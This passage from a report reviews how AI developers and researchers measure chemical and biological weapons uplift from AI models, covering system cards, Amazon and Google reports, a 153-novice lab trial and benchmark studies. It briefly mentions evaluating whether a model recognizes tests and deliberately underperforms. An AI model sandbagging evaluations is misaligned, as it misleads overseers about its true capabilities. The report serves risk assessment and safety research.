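The human tests changed from card to card, and Anthropic also retired many of the automated ones. The Claude Opus 4.5 card still included part of LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, as well as tests of creative biology, bioinformatics and short computational tasks. By the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had dropped every chemical and biological test that Opus 4.5 had saturated. It also removed the short computational tasks because it had found possible faults in their instructions and scoring.

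Anthropic plans to retire the test based on DNA suppliers' checks next, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means a design would work in a living system. The automatic grading can reject valid designs and accept useless ones. In the Mythos 5 card, a model reached the test's highest level of concern by succeeding on all screening methods for one target. The Mythos 5.1 card raised that requirement to all ten targets.

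Differences of a few points between models mean very little on the Virology Capabilities Test, which remains in use. When Anthropic updated the test's software, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, reversing their ranking even though neither model had changed.

Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of the long virology tasks, below the 0.80 mark and Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic examined the answers and found that they were shorter and left out small steps that earned points under the rubric. It reasonably concluded that the model had not become less dangerous. But this means that a low score on these tests does not lower Anthropic's estimate of the risk, and high scores are no longer surprising.

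Newer tests do not necessarily stay useful for longer. For the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic used a task in which models predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. The score to beat was that of an existing specialized AI model, and every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onward had already passed it. The test still showed one difference between the models, as Mythos 5 handled misleading training data better than the others.

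### Testing an earlier version of the model

Human trials and red teaming take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic cannot wait for the finished model. It runs them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, a copy saved during training. Any conclusion about the released model depends on the tested version having similar abilities.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked this by comparing the versions on automated tests, and found that their relevant abilities were comparable. Benchmarks are useful for this kind of comparison, but only for the abilities they measure, and they do not measure the creativity and strategic sense that the novel-weapons judgment depended on.

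For Mythos 5, Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final model, but expected them to be similar. For Mythos 5.1, it suspected that the helpful-only version had more pronounced weaknesses. Since those weaknesses were its main reason for placing the model below the novel-weapons threshold, the human tests may have understated the released model's capabilities. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and still considered the results relevant, but said the problem modestly reduced its confidence. The card's summary wrongly states that all the evaluations used the final snapshot.

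### More experts or better comparisons

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model was probably below the novel-weapons threshold. They objected that the decision depended too heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and asked Anthropic to involve more. They also wanted new automated tests, because human evaluations may become too slow as models improve. Finally, they asked for an independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence. Outside testers had examined the model's ability to do AI research, but the card describes no such check for chemical and biological risks.

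With only three chemists, adding experts would be worthwhile because it would make the ratings steadier, but the ratings would still be opinions about how much a model would help someone. If experts as a group overestimate or underestimate the model's value to less skilled users, asking 30 of them will reproduce the error. A small control group in the crop exercise would have added information that extra ratings could not.

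Anthropic continued to treat its models as above the known-weapons threshold and below the novel-weapons threshold, including Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the novel-weapons threshold.

The next Mythos model, Mythos 5.2, followed on November 9 with a larger human exercise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results for two scenarios with 16 participants each. The highest-rated report came from a team of specialists, and no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Meta's hacking study suggests that participants' opinions are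 not a reliable measure of how much a model helped.

Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, and that the work done with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4. The June estimate for Mythos 5 had averaged 72.5 days. The drop since June probably reflects different tasks rather than a decline in how much Anthropic's best model helps, so such estimates cannot track uplift over time unless the task stays the same.

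Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, but complains that Anthropic does not say what result would have changed its mind. He doubts that Anthropic's methods would catch a sudden improvement in advance. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic set thresholds for the results of both the human trials and the automated tests. The Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards give them only for the automated tests, although Anthropic now relies more on the human trials.

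## Amazon's Nova reports and Google's Gemini reports

Amazon and Google also keep their models' parameters private, but they have gathered very different evidence about biological risk. Amazon commissioned an uplift study with several hundred participants, far more than Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic reported for their planning trials. Google relied mainly on benchmarks and expert judgment, and its one human trial came from an outside laboratory.

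### Nova Premier: an uplift study without participants

Amazon's safety policy sets a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that adds materially to what public tools offer and lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes Amazon's first detailed assessment under this policy as a combination of automated benchmarks and independent "uplift" studies. But in the biological study it describes, nobody used the model to do a task. The consultancy Nemesys Insights chose 120 biology prompts, and three specialists scored the model's answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety.

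Of the 120 prompts, the model refused 17%, partly deflected 18% and directly answered the other 65%, or 78 prompts. These answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Specialists had judged that the model should definitely not answer 44 of those 78 prompts. Amazon reports a 61% failure rate, which implies that specialists had put about 72 of the 120 prompts in that category.

Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold. The exercise resembles expert red teaming more than a trial. It had no control condition, so even a score of 8.7 does not show uplift. All the prompts were about biology, so the only published evidence specific to chemistry was a multiple-choice benchmark.

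The benchmark scores guided Nemesys's study, and Amazon asked outside assessors for a final judgment on whether the model was within the threshold. Amazon did not publish what benchmark score or expert rating would have counted as crossing the threshold.

### Nova 2.0 Lite: nearly 800 participants

For its next report, Amazon had Nemesys run a study with human participants. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) report that nearly 800 people took part. They also ran five text benchmarks in biology and chemistry.

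| Benchmark | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (multiple-choice knowledge) | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP-Chem (multiple-choice knowledge) | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA (correcting a laboratory procedure) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in longer protocols) | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Nova 2.0 Lite scored about the same as Nova Premier, except on chemistry knowledge. Both models beat the 22.1% average of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

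In the human study, Nemesys found that the model improved the scientific and technical parts of people's plans for radiological attacks. None of the benchmarks was devoted to radiological weapons, so Amazon would probably have missed this if it had relied on them. Although the model had outscored the experts in biology, Nemesys judged it to be below the threshold there.

Nemesys placed the model below the overall threshold, and Amazon released it after strengthening its filters and monitoring for radiological topics. These safeguards would not have worked for an open-weight model such as Llama 3.

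Amazon also claims that the results in the other three domains confirm "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems". The results can support this only if participants used the model with those systems switched on, and the report does not make clear whether they did. Amazon describes the study in a single paragraph that omits its design, its scores and the size of the radiological uplift. Meta's five paragraphs on Llama 3 gave more detail about what participants did.

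Amazon published even less about people using the model for hacking. Testers worked on Hack The Box, the service Meta had used, and tried the model alone, with extra context, and as an assistant to a person. Amazon reports a marginal improvement in cloud security, "within 10% of human baseline", but does not say how many people took part or how it measured that baseline.

### Grading plans against a fixed threshold

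Gupta and colleagues supply many of the missing details, if their paper of July 2026 describes the same study. They also worked with Nemesys and found material uplift only for radiological weapons. But they do not name the model, and they count 527 participants, not nearly 800. (The group sizes in their own table add up to 531.)

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people. Participants generally needed at least one college course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it, although the nuclear exercise had no minimum. They reasoned that complete beginners could not act on a model's advice and that experts were already capable without it. The second reason is debatable, since the experts in OpenAI's 2024 trial gained more on average than the students.

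The first session lasted six hours. One group returned for four hours to revise their plans with the model, which the organizers presented under a false name to hide its developer. Facilitators removed remarks that would have shown graders that a participant had used a model. Gupta and colleagues call the study a randomized trial, but the only assignment rule they describe is an attempt to balance the groups' experience with language models.

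In each domain, about 45 people planned with the model from the start and about 90 planned without it. A single test on groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations. With a correction for 30 measures, roughly the number the researchers used per domain, the effect would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. Anthropic's protocol trial of Mythos Preview needed an effect about twice as large.

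A comparison with a control group shows whether a model improves people's plans, but not whether the improved plans are good enough to be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a fixed threshold based on past plots. For example, of 89 known biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 23 led to its use, so the threshold for delivering a biological weapon was 26%. Separate panels of technical and operational specialists estimated each plan's chance of success. The researchers averaged each panel's estimates for the plans written with the model and compared the lower average with the threshold.

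| Domain | Material uplift over the control condition | Estimated chance of delivery (threshold) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (threshold) | Share rated expert-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | no | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) | 69% |
| Biological | no | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) | 19% |
| Radiological | yes | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) | 68% |
| Nuclear | no | 8% (17%) | not assessed | 26% |

The last column comes from a separate test, in which specialists rated the quality of the model's instruction. The model passed the 10% threshold in all four domains. Specialists rated its instruction about equally good in chemistry and radiology, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. This is some of the best evidence that experts' ratings of a model's advice do not predict how much it helps people.

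The fixed threshold also makes up for a weakness in the uplift rule, which excludes any gain smaller than a tenth of a measure's range, or 10 percentage points for a probability. If a model raised the chance of mass casualties from 2% to 11%, the risk would rise more than fivefold without counting as material under the uplift rule, but it would exceed the fixed threshold of 3%. In biology, the technical specialists' average estimates for plans written with the model were 7% for delivery and 2.6% for mass casualties, so neither gain could have reached 10 points even if every plan written without the model had been rated at 0%. Biological uplift could still have qualified on other measures, such as accuracy.

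Gupta and colleagues lose much of this advantage by declaring uplift only when a model exceeds all the criteria at once. The chemical plans passed the mass-casualty threshold but failed the delivery threshold and the uplift rule, so they did not count as uplift. But passing a fixed threshold does not by itself show that the plans passed because of the model, since plans written without it might pass too.

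The thresholds are also questionable. The radiological delivery threshold is low because only three of 42 known plots succeeded, and 23% would have fallen short of the biology threshold. With so few plots, the underlying success rate could be as low as about 1.5% or as high as 19.5%, though the radiological plans exceeded the top of that range. More fundamentally, a specialist's estimate for a written plan and the success rate of real plots measure different things. Real plots can also fail because the plotters lose their nerve, run out of money or get arrested before they finish a plan.

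After the study, Amazon trained the model on examples targeting the radiological problem and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues write that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up tests, but they give no figures and do not say whether new participants took part.

### Gemini 3 Pro: expert judgment and a borrowed trial

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk if its help to people with low to medium resources would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) places Gemini 3 Pro below that level.

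Google's Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, but not on the Virology Capabilities Test. Google treats low scores as an indirect sign of safety and high scores as insufficient evidence of danger. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research group Epoch AI's review of eight AI companies' tests, found that public benchmarks were the most common kind of test and had all rapidly become saturated.

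Google's conclusion therefore depended more on experts. They found that the model's answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate but added little to what is on the web and lacked the detail an attacker would need to act on them. In a separate red-teaming exercise, experts tried to get useful information from the model for each stage of a scenario and compared it with a short summary of what the internet alone provides. They found minimal uplift, mostly saved time.

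The written summary gives Google's red teaming a baseline that many such exercises lack, and it costs much less than a control group. But it shows only what the person who wrote it could find online, which may differ from what an attacker would find. If that person searched unusually well, the model will seem less helpful than it would be to most people.

Outside testers reached a similar conclusion about chemical and biological risks. They thought the model could save technically trained users time but would help less trained users little, and sometimes make them do worse. If they are right, a study limited to non-experts, like Amazon's, would leave out the people who benefit most.

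Google also cited preliminary results from a randomized laboratory trial that Panoplia Laboratories ran and the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped fund. Novices worked either with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet only. This was probably the trial with 153 novices. Google did not report a biology trial of its own.

The report gives no figures from the trial but cites it as part of the evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not give dangerous uplift. A null result for an older model is weak support for that, since the newer model might give uplift that the older one did not. Google acknowledges that the models differ and calls the trial "a useful signal" about how a model's information translates into physical work. Several companies can share the cost of such a trial, but its results don't show how much their next models will help.

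Google did run a human study for the same report, but on manipulation. It recruited 610 people online to test whether the model could manipulate their beliefs and behavior, with a comparison group that read flashcards instead of talking to a chatbot. Google may have run its own trial on manipulation and not on biology because online conversations are much easier to study than laboratory work.

Google had also changed how it judged the risk. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had set off an early-warning alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but further analysis convinced it that the model had not. Google then revised its framework to focus on expected real-world harm rather than mainly on capability. Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the revised alert, but it scored higher than Deep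 Think on LAB-Bench, so the lack of an alert is not evidence that the newer model was less capable. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

### Gemini 4 Argon and earlier warnings

In April 2026 Google added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, they require Google to assess and reduce a significant risk before a model reaches the critical level. The lower thresholds suit evidence that builds up gradually, because Google can respond to a worrying trend without first deciding that a model is critically dangerous.

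Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has separate sections for the two kinds of threshold. It devotes about 12 pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. The Argon pages include more automated tests, independent outside testing, and a section on whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately does badly on them, the problem Mowshowitz raised about GPT-6.2.

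No section heading mentions a human uplift trial, although the threshold assessments could include one. The laboratory trial that Google cited for Gemini 3 Pro would now be weak evidence for Argon, because the Gemini model its participants used was released more than a year earlier.

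## The 153-person laboratory trial of 2025 and the reanalysis of its transcripts

The laboratory trial with 153 novices is the strongest public test of whether models with high benchmark scores give people practical help. Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. About 5% of the people who had the leading models of the time completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the transcripts, in which they attributed part of this result to wrong advice from the models.

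### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants began by learning to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and using cells to produce a harmless virus. The fifth was measuring an amount of RNA. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out one continuous project.

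Participants received a goal for each task but no written method, and no laboratory training except on safety. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that included unneeded items. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

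An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the companies' safety filters switched off. They also got GPT-5 when OpenAI released it two weeks before the trial ended. The control group's devices blocked AI tools, including AI answers in search results, and only four of the 76 later reported using AI. Everyone took the same four-hour course on language models before being assigned to a group.

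Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed those from both groups. Active Site registered its main outcome before the trial began, and its detailed analysis plan before the analysts learned who was in which group. After the trial, it made the virus task five times easier to pass because it had given participants too little material to reach the original standard. This change would be suspicious if the researchers had already known the group assignments.

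The trial was much better designed than the developers' own biology trials and had 15 times as many participants as the Los Alamos pilot. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for it, and staff from several AI companies, including Meta, helped design and run it. Registration and blinding left them little room to influence the result.

### Four completions against five

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) | Ratio | One-sided p-value |
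|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although people with models did better on four of the five tasks.

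The clearest sign of a benefit came in growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of the control group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). This subgroup result deserves less weight than the full comparison, because leaving people out after random assignment can unbalance the groups. The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

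Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group reached the step. This count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the steps are not independent. Everyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist.

To get a steadier estimate, the researchers combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that people with models would succeed about 1.4 times as often on a typical task of this kind as people without them. If the assumptions behind the analysis are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that the models help at all.

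### What so few completions can rule out

Active Site had expected 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. With 150 participants, it would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Only nine people completed the tasks, and two more in the model group would have put that group ahead of the control group.

Those nine people were probably unusually able. At least four people in each group succeeded both at cloning and at producing the virus, whereas only about two would have if success at one were unrelated to success at the other. The main result therefore depends heavily on which group a few talented people happened to be in.

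The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with the models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from about 7% to 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubled completion rate would need about 250 people in each group.

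Hong and colleagues conclude that average uplift on a task was "likely modest". That describes the pooled estimate of 1.4 but not the upper limit of 2.6, since few people would call the change modest if a model made a catastrophic attack 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

The trial is more informative about how many novices succeed with a model. Four of 77 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, so the models of mid-2025 did not enable even one in five beginners to complete these tasks in eight weeks. This conclusion does not depend on the control group. It is reassuring about the risk of many amateurs suddenly becoming capable, but less so about rare individuals, since five people completed the core tasks with neither AI nor a teacher.

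### Forecasts and benchmark scores

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Complete the core tasks with internet only | Complete them with models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
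| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual completion rates, mainly because they expected novices to do well with or without a model. But they also expected the smallest relative benefit from models, and the ratio they predicted is close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. There were only 17 virologists, so this may be luck.

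After forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 30 did not change their estimate. Such a small change seems sensible given the wide confidence interval. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed.

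Active Site had chosen the models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including a set of cloning problems and the Virology Capabilities Test, on which one of the models, o3, had already outscored most virologists. According to *LABBench2* (2026), which introduces a harder successor to LAB-Bench, models also surpassed human level on LAB-Bench's original cloning problems, though there are doubts about how well the human baseline was measured. In the laboratory trial, cloning was the only task on which participants with access to models did worse than the control group.

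Active Site had also wrongly expected models to help more with cloning than with growing cells. When planning the trial, it assumed that models would raise the success rate by 27 percentage points for cloning and 5 for growing cells. The success rate actually fell by 3 points for cloning and rose by 14 for growing cells.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

The gap between scores and results may exist because laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Some evidence from the trial supports this, as both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn to keep cells free of contamination, or to judge the cells' health by eye, better from a demonstration than from text.

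But the results suggest that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the main obstacle. The models seemed to raise the success rate most for growing cells, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor, and more than half of the control group managed it without the models. The models did worst on cloning, much of which people can plan at a desk.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, and that learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months. Only expert judgment, such as diagnosing an undocumented failure, takes years. They consider laboratory inexperience a weak safeguard.

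They argue that basic skills are common, citing the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual genetic engineering competition. Most of these people had teachers and well-equipped laboratories, so their skills are weak evidence of what someone could learn alone. Active Site's participants had the equipment but no teacher, and their results support part of the argument. Most learned to grow cells within eight weeks, but fewer than one in five in either group completed any of the three tasks that followed.

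### How the novices used the models

Participants may also not have used the models effectively. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can show a problem that a beginner cannot describe. Some participants hardly used the models, while others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) with them.

If poor use were the whole explanation, heavier users should have done better. They did slightly better at growing cells, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval was wide enough to include a substantial benefit. The comparison is also hard to interpret because people who get stuck may ask more questions, which could make heavy use look useless even if the answers helped.

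Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had the models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Frustration and effort were similar in both groups, which suggests that the first group was responding to the models' failings and not just to the difficulty of the work.

Benchmarks don't reveal this problem because experts write the questions, using the right terms and including the relevant facts. A novice may leave out the detail that matters and then follow bad advice for a week before finding out it was wrong.

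### Wrong advice in the transcripts

Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. Participants with access to models made their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and RAND. The researchers reconstructed each participant's timeline and studied the conversations with the models alongside the laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on one part of the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. People can make these choices on a computer, so a failure at this step is not evidence of poor manual skill.

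Rodriguez and colleagues counted the fragments each person used in their final attempt, rather than those they requested. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right fragments, but only 12 completed the task, which made it look as if most had failed at the laboratory work. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong fragments, and the notebooks showed that they often used those.

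| Cloning task, model group | Original data | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right fragments | 56 | 33 |
| Had the right fragments and method | not assessed | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Completions as a share of those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

A lack of manual skill looks much less important after the recount, because 31 of the 60 people began their final attempt with a plan that could not work, however carefully they carried it out.

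The others would probably have achieved less than 41% with a workable plan, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Counting only the final attempt could also misclassify some failures. Someone who chose the right fragments, made a mistake in the laboratory and then switched to the wrong fragments would count as having chosen wrongly.

Even so, better advice could have made a large difference on this task. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed it. That is 32% of the whole model group, compared with 18% of the control group.

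If the number of people with models who completed all three core tasks had also doubled, from four to eight, the main result might still have been null. The comparison would have been eight people with models against five without, the same counts as in the RNA task, where the p-value was 0.29.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The recount alone cannot show how many of the wrong choices came from a model, since participants could also have misunderstood or ignored good advice. It also does not show that the models gave worse guidance than the web, which would require the same recount for the control group, in which 14 people completed the task without AI.

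### How long the result stays valid

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most in 2025. The newer models also handle poorly written questions much better, which is especially relevant to novices. The researchers expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

Newer models are still unreliable at planning a whole cloning project. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, a benchmark published in October 2026, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required it to develop a full protocol. Even with ten attempts at each, it left 14 of the 50 tasks unsolved. The plans tended to contain errors that an experienced biologist would catch in a routine check, and rarely failed because the model lacked basic knowledge.

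A beginner cannot make that check and may not recognize the one good plan among ten. But Active Site's participants could find mistakes another way, by having their DNA sequenced within a day, and they could try again. A model that is often nearly right may therefore help a persistent beginner more than would be expected from its pass rate.

Findings about AI models generally go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% as expired, meaning the effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less, and another 34% as weakened. Most of the expired findings were about things older models could not do, such as counting letters or citing real sources.

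Bad advice about DNA fragments is the same kind of failure, so the model group's result is likely to become outdated quickly. The control group's completion rate should stay relevant longer because it depends on what novices can do with the web. METR considers this baseline one of the trial's main benefits, since experts had disagreed widely about how capable novices are.

By the time Active Site published the result in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, the models that participants had used were out of date. Putting the participants' questions to a new model can show whether its answers have improved, but not what people would achieve with them, because someone who gets a better first answer will do something different in the laboratory and ask a different second question.

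After seeing the result, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7% of people with access to models to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The forecasters did not yet know how many participants had used an unworkable plan.

### Novices or trained biologists

Even if the trial were repeated with current models, critics could object that novices are the wrong people to study. A model might do little for a beginner but help someone with a few years of training a great deal, because they already have the manual skills, know what to ask and can reject a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason their result differs from reports that AI has sped up the work of trained researchers.

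Earlier trials do not settle whether experts or novices benefit more from AI models, since experts seemed to gain more in OpenAI's 2024 study and novices in Meta's hacking study. In Active Site's trial, participants' earlier experience of biology made no clear difference to how much the models helped them grow cells. But all of them were close to beginners, so this is weak evidence about people with PhDs.

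The best reply to the objection is that some of the developers' thresholds, such as OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's known-weapons threshold, concern people with little or only basic training. There are also far more novices than trained virologists, so if a model could replace training, many more people could attempt an attack. A trial with experts could not detect that effect.

Trials with experts are also harder to run. METR points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure, and that dangerous research needs closer oversight. Experts also vary widely in ability, so a trial would need large groups.

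A null result among novices is not evidence about trained people. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, for example, concerns teams with expert backing, so Active Site's trial has little bearing on it. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, and Active Site suggests that future trials could include PhD students.

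## Novices, experts and models on the same biology benchmarks

Human trials and benchmarks usually use different tasks, so it is hard to tell how much a model's ability improves its users' performance. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer) by giving benchmark questions to people. The study, led by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, compared novices with only the internet, novices who also had AI models, experts, and models working alone. Novices with models did much better than those without and often beat the experts, but they often scored below the models they were using.

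### Eight sets of questions and tasks

The study had 57 participants. Ten of them, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered the six sets of shorter questions over two months. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program in Python. They worked on the two sets of long tasks, and most did only one task.

| Task set | Subject | Questions or tasks used | Time limit for each |
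|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | practical work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | common laboratory methods | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | practical biology research | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | very rare specialist knowledge | 20 | 6 hours |
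| Humanity's Last Exam | questions at the limits of expert knowledge | 18 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | design and programming tasks | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | a design project in several parts | 1 | 13 hours |

SecureBio keeps World Class Biology and the tests on human pathogens and molecular biology private, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). This makes it harder for participants to look up the answers. A few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers.

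The ten people who answered the shorter questions alternated between working with models and working without them. This largely avoids the problem of the fixed order in Meta's hacking study, but participants could still apply what they had learned from a model to later questions they answered without one. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47 participants to only one of these two conditions.

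Participants with model access could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Every half hour, all participants submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since their last submission.

In the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests, each question lists four to ten statements, and the answer is correct only if it picks out all the true ones. Someone guessing at random on a question with five statements would be right about 3% of the time.

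### How much the models helped

The table gives the average scores that the study reports in its text. A dash means the text gives no figure. The DNA design task is part of ABC-Bench, and its expert and model scores come from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026).

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
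| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
| DNA design task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 33% | 71% and 96% (two Claude models from 2025) |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight task sets. The exception was Long-Form Virology, where the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, so there was less information for a model to add.

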